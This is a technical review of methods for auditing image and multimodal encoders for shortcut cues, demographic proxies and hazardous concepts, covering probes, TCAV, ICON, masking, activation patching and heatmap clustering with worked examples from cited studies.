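# Auditing vision and multimodal encoders for spurious and hazardous concepts

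## What an encoder audit looks for

An image encoder is the part of a computer vision system that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A second part, the readout, turns the vectors into a decision, such as a diagnosis, a score for a car's planned path or a flag on an uploaded photograph. Developers usually train an encoder once, on a very large collection of images, and then attach different readouts for different jobs. A multimodal encoder handles text as well as images.

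An encoder audit examines which concepts the encoder's vectors represent and which of those concepts the model's decisions depend on. A model can score well by relying on the wrong features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well while learning very little about the disease.

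### From picture to decision

Many current encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder cuts an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the encoder adds numbers that mark the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, which mix information between patches and process each vector separately. The output is one vector, or embedding, for each patch and one for the class token, which serves as the embedding of the whole image.

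*RootQuantV2* (2026), which measures plant roots from photographs, uses an encoder with typical input and output sizes. The encoder splits each 896-by-896-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, producing a 56-by-56 grid of 3,136 patch embeddings with 1,024 numbers each. These numbers are unlabeled, so most of the work of an audit is finding which combinations of them represent a chest drain or a red light.

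The readout can be as small as a single linear layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use one to adapt their encoder to a new task, computing one weighted sum of the class token's values per class. Tasks that depend on places within the image, such as outlining an organ, need the patch embeddings instead. *SegDINO* (2025) keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a light decoder on these embeddings. A language model can also be the readout. In MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, the encoder converts each image into 256 tokens that go to the language model along with a written prompt (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025). Only the encoder takes in the image directly in such a system (*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026), so the language model cannot access a detail missing from the embeddings.

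### Three ways to train an encoder

A supervised encoder learns from labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one on up to 303 million images in 18,000 classes. The encoder can lower its training error by using anything in an image that helps separate the classes, whether or not it is part of the object.

Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. The best-known are Meta's DINO family, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present the third generation in *DINOv3*. Training takes two large and eight small crops of each image and pushes the network to produce matching outputs for crops of the same image. Another objective has the network reconstruct the embeddings of hidden patches. The training data included 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts.

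Image-text encoders learn from captions. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. A batch of N images and their captions has N² possible pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. A user can then sort bird photographs without any labelled examples by embedding the phrases "a waterbird" and "a landbird" and assigning each photograph to the closer phrase.

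The training task affects which flaws appear. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) traced which parts of two images made their embeddings similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a text logo in the corner, while two self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the truck. For pictures of fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the frame. The paper attributes the difference to the training tasks, since text and faces help to match an image with its caption, and people near the centre remain after random cropping. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell moderately, from 85.0% to 80.5%, when every test image had a logo.

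### One encoder in many products

The main economic advantage of these encoders is that they can be reused. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes MedSigLIP, a medical image-text encoder that Google offers on its own for classification and retrieval and builds into MedGemma. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists the same encoder in the next version. The root measurements and segmentation models above both use DINOv3, and *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapts it to find manipulated regions in photographs.

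If an encoder groups images by the wrong cue, every readout starts from that grouping. Kauffmann and colleagues found an example when they trained a COVID-19 classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical encoder of the CLIP type. They used 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and 535 X-rays from a newer collection with several sources. Class-balanced accuracy was 88.6%. The classifier labeled every older image correctly, but on the newer collection its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The embeddings of COVID-positive scans were similar largely because of text annotations on the films. Another diagnostic tool built on PubMedCLIP could inherit this weakness, and its developers would have no particular reason to suspect it. A tool won't always inherit it, because a readout may give the cue no weight and some developers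 retrain the encoder for their own task.

### Shortcuts, proxies and hazardous concepts

To an auditor, a concept is a property of images that a person can name and check. Whether a concept is a problem depends on what the system is for.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for it and fails elsewhere, so a decision should not use it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to separate stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but only as well as guessing when the arrangement changed. An ordinary test set is drawn at random from the same source as the training set, so a network could score well on it using either position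 or shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use. The first covers any feature that is accurate on familiar data but fails when the data shift, the second any feature whose link with the label is not causal, and the third any feature that small adversarial changes to the image can break. These definitions can disagree. For example, a non-causal cue that holds in every hospital tested so far is a shortcut under the second definition but not yet under the first.

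Li and colleagues propose a comparison between two features instead. Suppose a classifier separates water birds from land birds, and the two features are the background and the bird. Take pairs of images. Score a pair 1 if the classifier gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the two images truly share a label. Let S be the average score over pairs with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and S(bird) the average over pairs with different birds on the same background. Then

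shortcut bias = [S(bird) − S] / 2.

A classifier that relies only on the background scores 0 − 1 = −1 on the first set of pairs and 1 − 0 = 1 on the second, so its bias is 1. One that relies only on the bird scores 0 on both, so its bias is 0. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird whenever the bias is positive. Li and colleagues also prove that if a fully correct feature exists and the classifier is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then some shortcut exists relative to that feature. This is a weak guarantee for an auditor because the shortcut need not be anything a person could name.

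A demographic proxy is a cue that makes a decision depend on race, sex, age or another group trait. An encoder for chest X-rays may well carry a patient's sex, since anatomy differs, but this is a fault only if a decision depends on it without medical reason. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% for the worst combination of hair colour and gender. The cue can also be something associated with the trait. When Sagawa and colleagues used a training method that protects the worst-served group, but replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four distractors, accuracy for the worst of the original groups was still 78.9%, compared with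 86.7% using the true gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same settings.

Hazardous concepts are harmful visual content, such as sexual, violent or hateful imagery. A content filter like the one in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) has to recognise this imagery, so it fails if the encoder does not represent it or the readout ignores it. In a retrieval or image-generation model, the same representation may be unwanted because it can help a user find or produce the material. The choice of training data affects both uses. Siméoni and colleagues report that the Instagram images used for DINOv3 had already passed the platform's moderation. Such screening probably makes harmful images rarer in training, which would suit a search engine better than a filter.

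The same cue can also change category from one task to another. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a visible drain in an X-ray predicts the diagnosis well. The drain is still a shortcut for a model meant to diagnose pneumothorax, because the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have one yet. But a model that counts medical devices on X-rays has to detect the drain, and an encoder with that concept erased would be useless for the task.

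*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of a cue that people cannot see. Cameras and JPEG compression leave faint traces in the pixels, and encoders pick these up because some subjects tend to come with certain camera settings. The traces interfere with recognising objects, yet the networks most sensitive to them were noticeably better at detecting AI-generated images. A list of an encoder's "spurious" concepts therefore has to state which readout it applies to.

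### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to contain a known shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the four group sizes as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. *AIM* (2025) notes that a harder version is also common, in which every bird in the training set appears on its matching background.

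An average over all images hides failures on small groups. The table shows made-up results for a classifier on 1,000 test images, with the groups in roughly the same proportions as in the training set.

| Correct answers (invented numbers) | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 693 of 700 (99%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Waterbird | 12 of 20 (60%) | 228 of 240 (95%) |

The classifier gets 693 + 32 + 12 + 228 = 965 images right, an average accuracy of 96.5%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four cells, is 60%, for waterbirds on land. If the four groups counted equally, the average would be 83.5%. Accuracy on waterbirds falls by 35 points from water to land, which gives a rough idea of how much the background matters. The two cells contain different birds, so a stricter test would paste the same bird onto both backgrounds.

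Twenty images are too few for a firm estimate, because the standard error on that 60% is about 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each kind of bird equally between backgrounds in the test set. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness was not visible in its training results.

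### The four questions of an audit

Auditors first test whether the concept is present in the embedding, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from embeddings. Stojnić and colleagues trained probes to predict JPEG settings and camera models from the embeddings of frozen encoders, and the probes' accuracy was well above chance.

Whether a decision uses a concept is a separate question from whether the encoder represents it. Stojnić and colleagues tested use by classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours, once when it shared its compression with images of the right class and once when it shared it with images of the wrong classes. The gap in accuracy shows how much compression affects the result. When the team trained CLIP-style networks on data with stronger links between camera settings and subject, interference with recognition rose consistently,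 while the probe results were less conclusive. A readout can also leave useful information unused. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedGemma with its own encoder, MedSigLIP, on four sets of skin images. MedSigLIP alone, choosing among the same class names by image-text similarity, was on average 10.26 percentage points more accurate. The language model, or its connection to the encoder, was evidently losing information that the encoder had captured.

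Auditors also have to ask whether they could have discovered the concept without being told about it. Worst-group accuracy doesn't help with discovery, because someone must already have thought of the background and labelled it. In the COVID-19 study, splitting the results by source required knowing where each X-ray came from, whereas the similarity analysis that exposed the text annotations didn't require that information. A person still had to look at the highlighted regions and realise that text has nothing to do with the disease.

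Finally, an audit tests whether the concept can be removed and whether removing it helps. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide JPEG settings from a classifier. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other camera traces, and ordinary recognition stayed about the same or improved slightly. On altered images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, the most sensitive encoders improved the most, while DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with, sometimes got worse.

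## Whether a named concept is present or used

An auditor who suspects a particular cue, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, can test for it directly. The test requires a trained model and an audit set of images not used in training, each labeled for whether it shows a ruler. A cue that is easy to read from the model's embeddings is not necessarily one the model relies on. Reliance is the degree to which the model's decision changes when only the cue changes. Auditors have often inferred reliance from readability, and much of the recent research examines why that inference fails.

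### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an image's embedding by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as containing a ruler if the sum passes a threshold. The auditor leaves the encoder unchanged, fits the weights on part of the audit set and measures accuracy on the held-out rest. If accuracy is high there, the ruler is decodable from the embeddings. For a concept with a numerical value, such as a patient's age, the auditor fits a linear regression instead and reports R², the share of the variation in age that the embeddings predict.

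Accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 95% of the images have no ruler, a probe that always predicts "no ruler" is 95% accurate. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) scores yes-or-no probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level prediction and 1 for perfect prediction.

Probes can also show where in a network a concept becomes readable. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that linear classifiers could pick out colours at every layer of an image classifier, but identified people and objects more accurately in the later layers.

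### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim and colleagues' main contribution was to reuse the probe's weights as a direction. The auditor collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, passes both through the model up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. The example images need not come from the model's training data, and a small number can be enough. Using 30 search-engine images per concept, the team found that "arms" mattered more to a network recognising dumbbells than the other concepts they tried.

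Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then estimates how a class score responds to the concept. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, let h be the score that the rest of the model computes for the class, and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

which gives the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move a very small distance along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

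Suppose an auditor tests the concept "chest drain" on four X-rays labelled pneumothorax and gets derivatives of +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and −1.0 (invented numbers). A small step towards "drain" raises the pneumothorax score for three of the four images, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75. But the average derivative is −0.1, so the same step would lower the pneumothorax score on average. TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, and Kim and colleagues note that an auditor could use a measure that includes their sizes.

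The TCAV score is even cruder when the readout is a single linear layer on the embedding, as is common. The gradient is then the same for every image, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. In this case the derivative itself is more informative, especially when compared with the derivatives for random directions.

Any set of images will produce a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each against a different batch of random images. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The test guards against directions that change from run to run, but it doesn't detect a direction that is wrong in the same way every time.

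Many of the results were plausible. "Red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, and "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a network that had no gender labels. To test the method where the answer was approximately known, the team trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without words showed how much it depended on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in every network, and for cucumbers the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. In a user study, people who saw heat maps of influential pixels did little better than chance at telling whether the picture or the caption mattered more.

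A medical example shows how an auditor might use TCAV scores. A model graded diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a relatively high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would want the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

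### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

TCAV treats the classifier's weights as the direction in which embeddings move when the concept is added, but the two directions can differ. In an invented example, an encoder produces only two numbers, a and b. A plaster on the skin adds 1 to a, and a brighter photograph adds 2 to both.

| Photograph (invented numbers) | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
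| Dark, no plaster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no plaster | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dark, plaster | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, plaster | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A detector can't identify plasters from a alone, because a bright photograph without a plaster has a higher a than a dark photograph with one. Subtracting b cancels the brightness, so the best linear detector uses a − b and classifies every photograph correctly. Its direction is (1, −1), although adding a plaster moves the embedding along (1, 0).

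Now suppose the readout uses b alone as its melanoma score. A plaster never changes b, so it does not affect the decision, even though a probe detects it perfectly. TCAV would wrongly indicate an effect. The gradient of the score is (0, 1), and its product with the concept vector (1, −1) is −1 for every image, up to the vector's scaling. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which an auditor would read as a plaster lowering the melanoma score in every case. TCAV can also miss a real effect. If the readout used a + b, each plaster would raise the score by 1, but the derivative along (1, −1) would be zero.

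To address this problem, *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking the average embedding of images with the concept and subtracting the average embedding of images without it. In the table, this gives (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), the direction in which a plaster actually moves the embedding. The paper also reports a two-dimensional experiment with a model that was insensitive to the concept. Rotating the direction of the unrelated variation changed the sensitivity measured with the detector's direction, while the sensitivity measured with the difference of averages stayed at zero. The detector's direction can also be misleading when the embedding numbers have different scales. Multiplying one number by 1,000 makes the concept's effect on it larger but the detector's weight on it smaller. Rescaling the numbers beforehand helps, but auditors often skip that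 step.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into skin images and brightened hand X-rays, so they could calculate the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. They also used computer-generated birds in which each class had one defining part, such as a wing or beak. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction on all three datasets, while the detector's direction better separated images with the concept from those without it. The networks had to use the defining part to classify the birds, and TCAV with the difference of averages gave the highest possible influence score in two networks where TCAV with detectors scored lower. Both did equally well in a third network. The detector is therefore the better choice for checking whether an image contains a plaster,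 and the difference of averages is better for estimating the plaster's effect.

It fails, however, when the concept tends to appear together with something else. Suppose the audit set has four photographs with plasters, three bright and one dark, and four without, one bright and three dark. The difference of averages is now (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1). The readout that uses only b seems to respond to plasters but actually responds to brightness.

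### Decodability and use in trained networks

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with a direct test of whether a model uses a concept. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles until it was 100% accurate. They then used activation patching, which copies an embedding from the model's run on one image into its run on another at a chosen layer, then lets the second run continue. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied embedding at that layer influences the answer.

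One pair was a picture with two objects and the same picture with one of them removed. When the researchers copied the shared object's middle-layer embedding from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Yet probes could not read the count accurately from such embeddings. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the embeddings no longer changed the answer. This model's readout uses the embedding called the class token. Probes could read the count from the class token by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

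A plausible explanation is that the model moves information from the objects to the class token in the middle layers. After that, the objects' embeddings still contain the count but no longer affect the class token. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, and the evidence comes from one small model, simple shapes and 20 pairs of images. The evidence also covers only one readout, so a decoder that takes the patch embeddings could use information that the counting readout did not use.

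Probe accuracy was a poor guide to causal influence in a much larger model too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on two kinds of task. A probe on all the activations in one layer distinguished the tasks with 100% accuracy. Random single directions averaged 82.5% because the tasks were easy to distinguish by their wording. The direction with the strongest causal effect in that layer reached only 54.0%, so an auditor who ranked directions by probe accuracy would have overlooked it.

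Together these experiments show that neither high nor low probe accuracy establishes whether a model relies on a concept. A probe can still show that information about the concept is available, which may be a reason to check whether a new readout uses it.

### How ICON divides up a layer

Probes and CAVs test one concept at a time, so a concept can seem important only because it correlates with another. If a model relies on a patient's sex, for example, income or body mass index may also seem important. ICON, which Rane and colleagues released in August 2026, analyses all the labelled concepts together. For each layer, it estimates how much of the variance in the activations is associated with each concept, and how much with none of them.

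The auditor puts the concept labels in one table, C, with a row for each image, a column for each concept, and an extra column for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. A second table, H, contains the layer's activations for the same images. ICON first rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

ICON next applies partial least squares, a statistical method for relating two large sets of correlated variables. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of H and a weighted sum of the columns of C that vary together as strongly as possible, choosing weights u and v, each of length 1, to maximise Cov(Hu, Cv). The first pair might link a pattern of activations to a mixture of "microscope" and "melanoma". ICON then subtracts from each table what its own sum accounts for and looks for another pair. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance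 between the original tables. The resulting activation patterns are uncorrelated, so their shares of the layer's variance can be added without double counting.

ICON then divides each pattern among the concepts. It ranks them by the size of their weights in v and adds them to a regression one by one, starting with the largest. It credits each concept only with the additional variance explained when that concept is added, so any variance that two correlated concepts both explain is credited to the higher-ranked one.

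In an invented example, one pattern makes up 40% of a layer's variance. The concept "microscope" has the largest weight and explains 60% of the pattern. "Timestamp" often appears in the same images and would explain 25% of the pattern by itself, but it adds only 2 percentage points once "microscope" is in the regression. The importance of "microscope" is therefore 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the layer's variance, and that of "timestamp" is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8%. Testing "timestamp" separately would have given 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. If there are no other patterns or concepts, the remaining 75.2% of the layer's variance is unexplained.

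For every layer, the importance of all the concepts, the importance of the outcome and the unexplained share add up to 1, so an auditor can follow a concept from layer to layer and compare a yes-or-no concept with a numerical one such as age. A large unexplained share may mean that the list of concepts is incomplete, or that the layer represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method misses. ICON can't distinguish between these causes.

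The rule for assigning shared variance is a convention, because the data do not determine which of two correlated concepts it should be attributed to. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it may attribute too little variance to a concept the model really uses when a correlated concept has a larger weight.

### ICON on simulated images and skin cancer

Rane and colleagues tested ICON against known answers by generating small images of coloured shapes and training 90 networks on them. They defined 100 concepts. A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept in the simulation. Only 15 of the concepts affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though 60 of them correlated with concepts that did.

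The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, after both are rescaled to add up to 1. An error of 0.34 means 34% of the total importance went to the wrong concepts. The table compares ICON with the best of seven other methods at each layer. Marginal R² measures how much variance a concept explains by itself, and partial R² measures how much explained variance is lost when that concept is removed from a regression on all the concepts.

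| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON was clearly better at the two internal layers and slightly worse than partial R² at the output, where there is only one number to explain and ordinary regression works well. Its main advantage was handling correlated concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, compared with at most 1.2 times for ICON. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the last internal layer.

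The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probe and CAV scores are on other scales, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of those methods' error. Partial R² is also a share of variance, so its results are a fairer benchmark. Even ICON's error of 0.34 is too large for an auditor to rely on small differences between concepts.

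The skin-cancer test used ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, and an artefact that looks like the edge of a microscope lens. The researchers trained ten networks, inserting the artefact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. To measure reliance separately, they compared each network's accuracy on test images with the artefact inserted at the same rate as in training and on test images without it. Accuracy was higher with the artefact by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at the 10% rate and by 7.0 points for the one trained at the 90% rate. ICON's importance score for the artefact at the output rose from about 0% in the network trained without it to 43% in the most affected network.

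The researchers then checked for false alarms using the clean network, which could not have learned to use the artefact as a sign of melanoma because the artefact was absent from its training data. They tested it on nine audit sets in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON's importance score for the artefact stayed below 1% throughout, while the probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total across all concepts. A similar test used a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data but often appeared with the microscope artefact in the audit set. ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%. The score from the difference-of-averages version of TCAV was about 9%, and the score from the original version ranged from 0.5% to 11% across similar audit sets.

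The probe was right about what the images contained. Both the clean network and one trained with the artefact in 40% of melanoma images represented the artefact in their early layers. The clean network filtered it out before the output, while the other kept it through to the output. Following the artefact across layers showed this difference much more clearly than a score from any one layer.

These percentages are shares of only the variance that the listed concepts and diagnoses explain together. Around 80% or more of the total variance was unexplained at every hidden layer, as was about 55% at the output of the clean network and 42% at the output of the one trained at the 40% rate. The skin-cancer tests also left out a difficult case, in which a network uses the artefact and nearly every melanoma image in the audit set has it. ICON might then attribute much of the shortcut's effect to the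 diagnosis.

ICON also needs an audit set with a label for every concept, and the unexplained share can show that something is missing from the list but not what it is. Because ICON is observational, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. When ICON singled out sex in a brain-scan model, for example, they retrained the model on data balanced by sex.

### Changing the cue itself

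The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on a concept is to change the concept in the image and see how the model's decision changes. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates this for concepts that an auditor can describe in words. An image-text encoder finds the 50 images in a collection that best match a phrase such as "a person smiling", then finds the patches in those images that match the phrase. The method covers up these patches. The concept's effect is the drop in the model's probability for a class, averaged over the images. The method doesn't require concept labels or access to the model's internals.

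The team also compared TCAV scores with reference values, which they obtained by blacking out the labelled region for each concept in 100 images and measuring the change in the output. On the faces in CelebA, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across three networks. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, it was between 0.03 and 0.12. Tokas and colleagues report better agreement for their own method, but that method resembles the procedure used to produce the reference values. They ran an additional experiment to address this objection.

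Masking is an imperfect reference. A black rectangle is an unusual input that may affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to the concept, and covering the mouth hides lipstick as well as a smile. Some concepts, such as image brightness, have no region to cover. The low correlations are still a good reason not to trust a TCAV ranking of concepts without another test.

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026), a paper from an ICML machine-learning workshop, compared a model trained on data containing a shortcut with a model trained without it. The researchers used automated concept discovery to find visual patterns in the first model that might carry the shortcut. These patterns predicted the label in biased data but not after the data changed. The second model represented the same patterns as distinct, coherent concepts, and they predicted the label again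 when the researchers restored the biased distribution. A model can therefore represent a shortcut clearly without having learned to depend on it. The evidence for reliance came from weakening the patterns, which changed how the predictions depended on them.

Where an intervention takes place also affects the answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, a study from November 2026, ran classifiers on pairs of images that differed only in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they took the embeddings at the cue's original location from the cue-free run and put them into the run with the cue. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

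withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − cue-free score).

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with a water background and 5 without it (invented numbers). If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, it removes 2.7 of the 3 points the background added, so withdrawability is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.1.

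Wang and Lu tested two types of network on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object are shortcuts. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs began to spread beyond the cue's location before withdrawability fell. Withdrawability then dropped and stayed low in 86% to 93% of cases, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, at a point Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in.

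In the paper subtitled *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, the researchers remove the cue from only one place inside the network, after the classifier has already processed it. The subtitle does not mean that the classifier responds to a cue that was never in its input. The cue-free score is defined as the classifier's score on an image that never contained the background. The result fits Huang and Chang's finding that changing the objects' embeddings in their counting model had no effect once the information had moved elsewhere. An auditor who tests only a late layer at the cue's location could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the cue.

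Wang and Lu used this finding to build a correction called Evidence Reset. A small added network chooses a layer before lock-in, and another replaces the embeddings at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would have been without the cue. Averaged over the two types of network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% with ordinary training to 93.8% with Evidence Reset, compared with 91.0% for the training method of Sagawa and colleagues. On UrbanCars it rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. But Evidence Reset needs a mask showing the cue's location in every image, even after training. On Waterbirds, that mask is everything outside the bird's outline, so it also gives the location of the bird the classifier is supposed to recognise.

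## How concepts are discovered without a list

Probes, concept vectors and ICON can only test concepts that someone has already listed. In discovery methods, an algorithm first sorts a model's heatmaps or activations into recurring patterns, and a person or another model then decides what each pattern shows.

### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to one decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, computes it by starting from the class score and working backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance R(j) among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions z(i, j):

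R(i) = Σ_j [z(i, j) / Σ_k z(k, j)] × R(j).

If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two get relevance 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the class score.

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and a cue that occurs in few images may never come up. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The auditor computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks them all to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. One possible measure, given by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is

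s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls.

Spectral clustering then groups the heatmaps so that similarity is high within groups and low between them. It puts the similarities in a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. Groups with no links between them would each contribute an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In practice, three eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap, suggest three groups. The auditor looks at examples from each group and judges whether the basis for the model's decision is valid.

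Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors rather than a neural network, using the horse pictures in the public dataset PASCAL VOC 2007. They found four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another, to hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two showed a source tag in the corner, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

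The team had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows only that clustering can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is better evidence of discovery. They had inspected a neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing wrong with aeroplanes. SpRAy showed a large eigengap for that class, and in one group of heatmaps the network was responding to the padding that made the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

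The tag's split into two groups also shows a weakness in SpRAy, which compares heatmaps position by position and so may fail to group a cue that moves around the image. Delzer and Bender suggest using relevance scores from a deeper layer, which can also separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) changed how auditors view the results by plotting the intermediate coordinates from spectral clustering on a two-dimensional map, where a person can see the groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies such maps to brain scans and clusters the scans themselves as well as the heatmaps.

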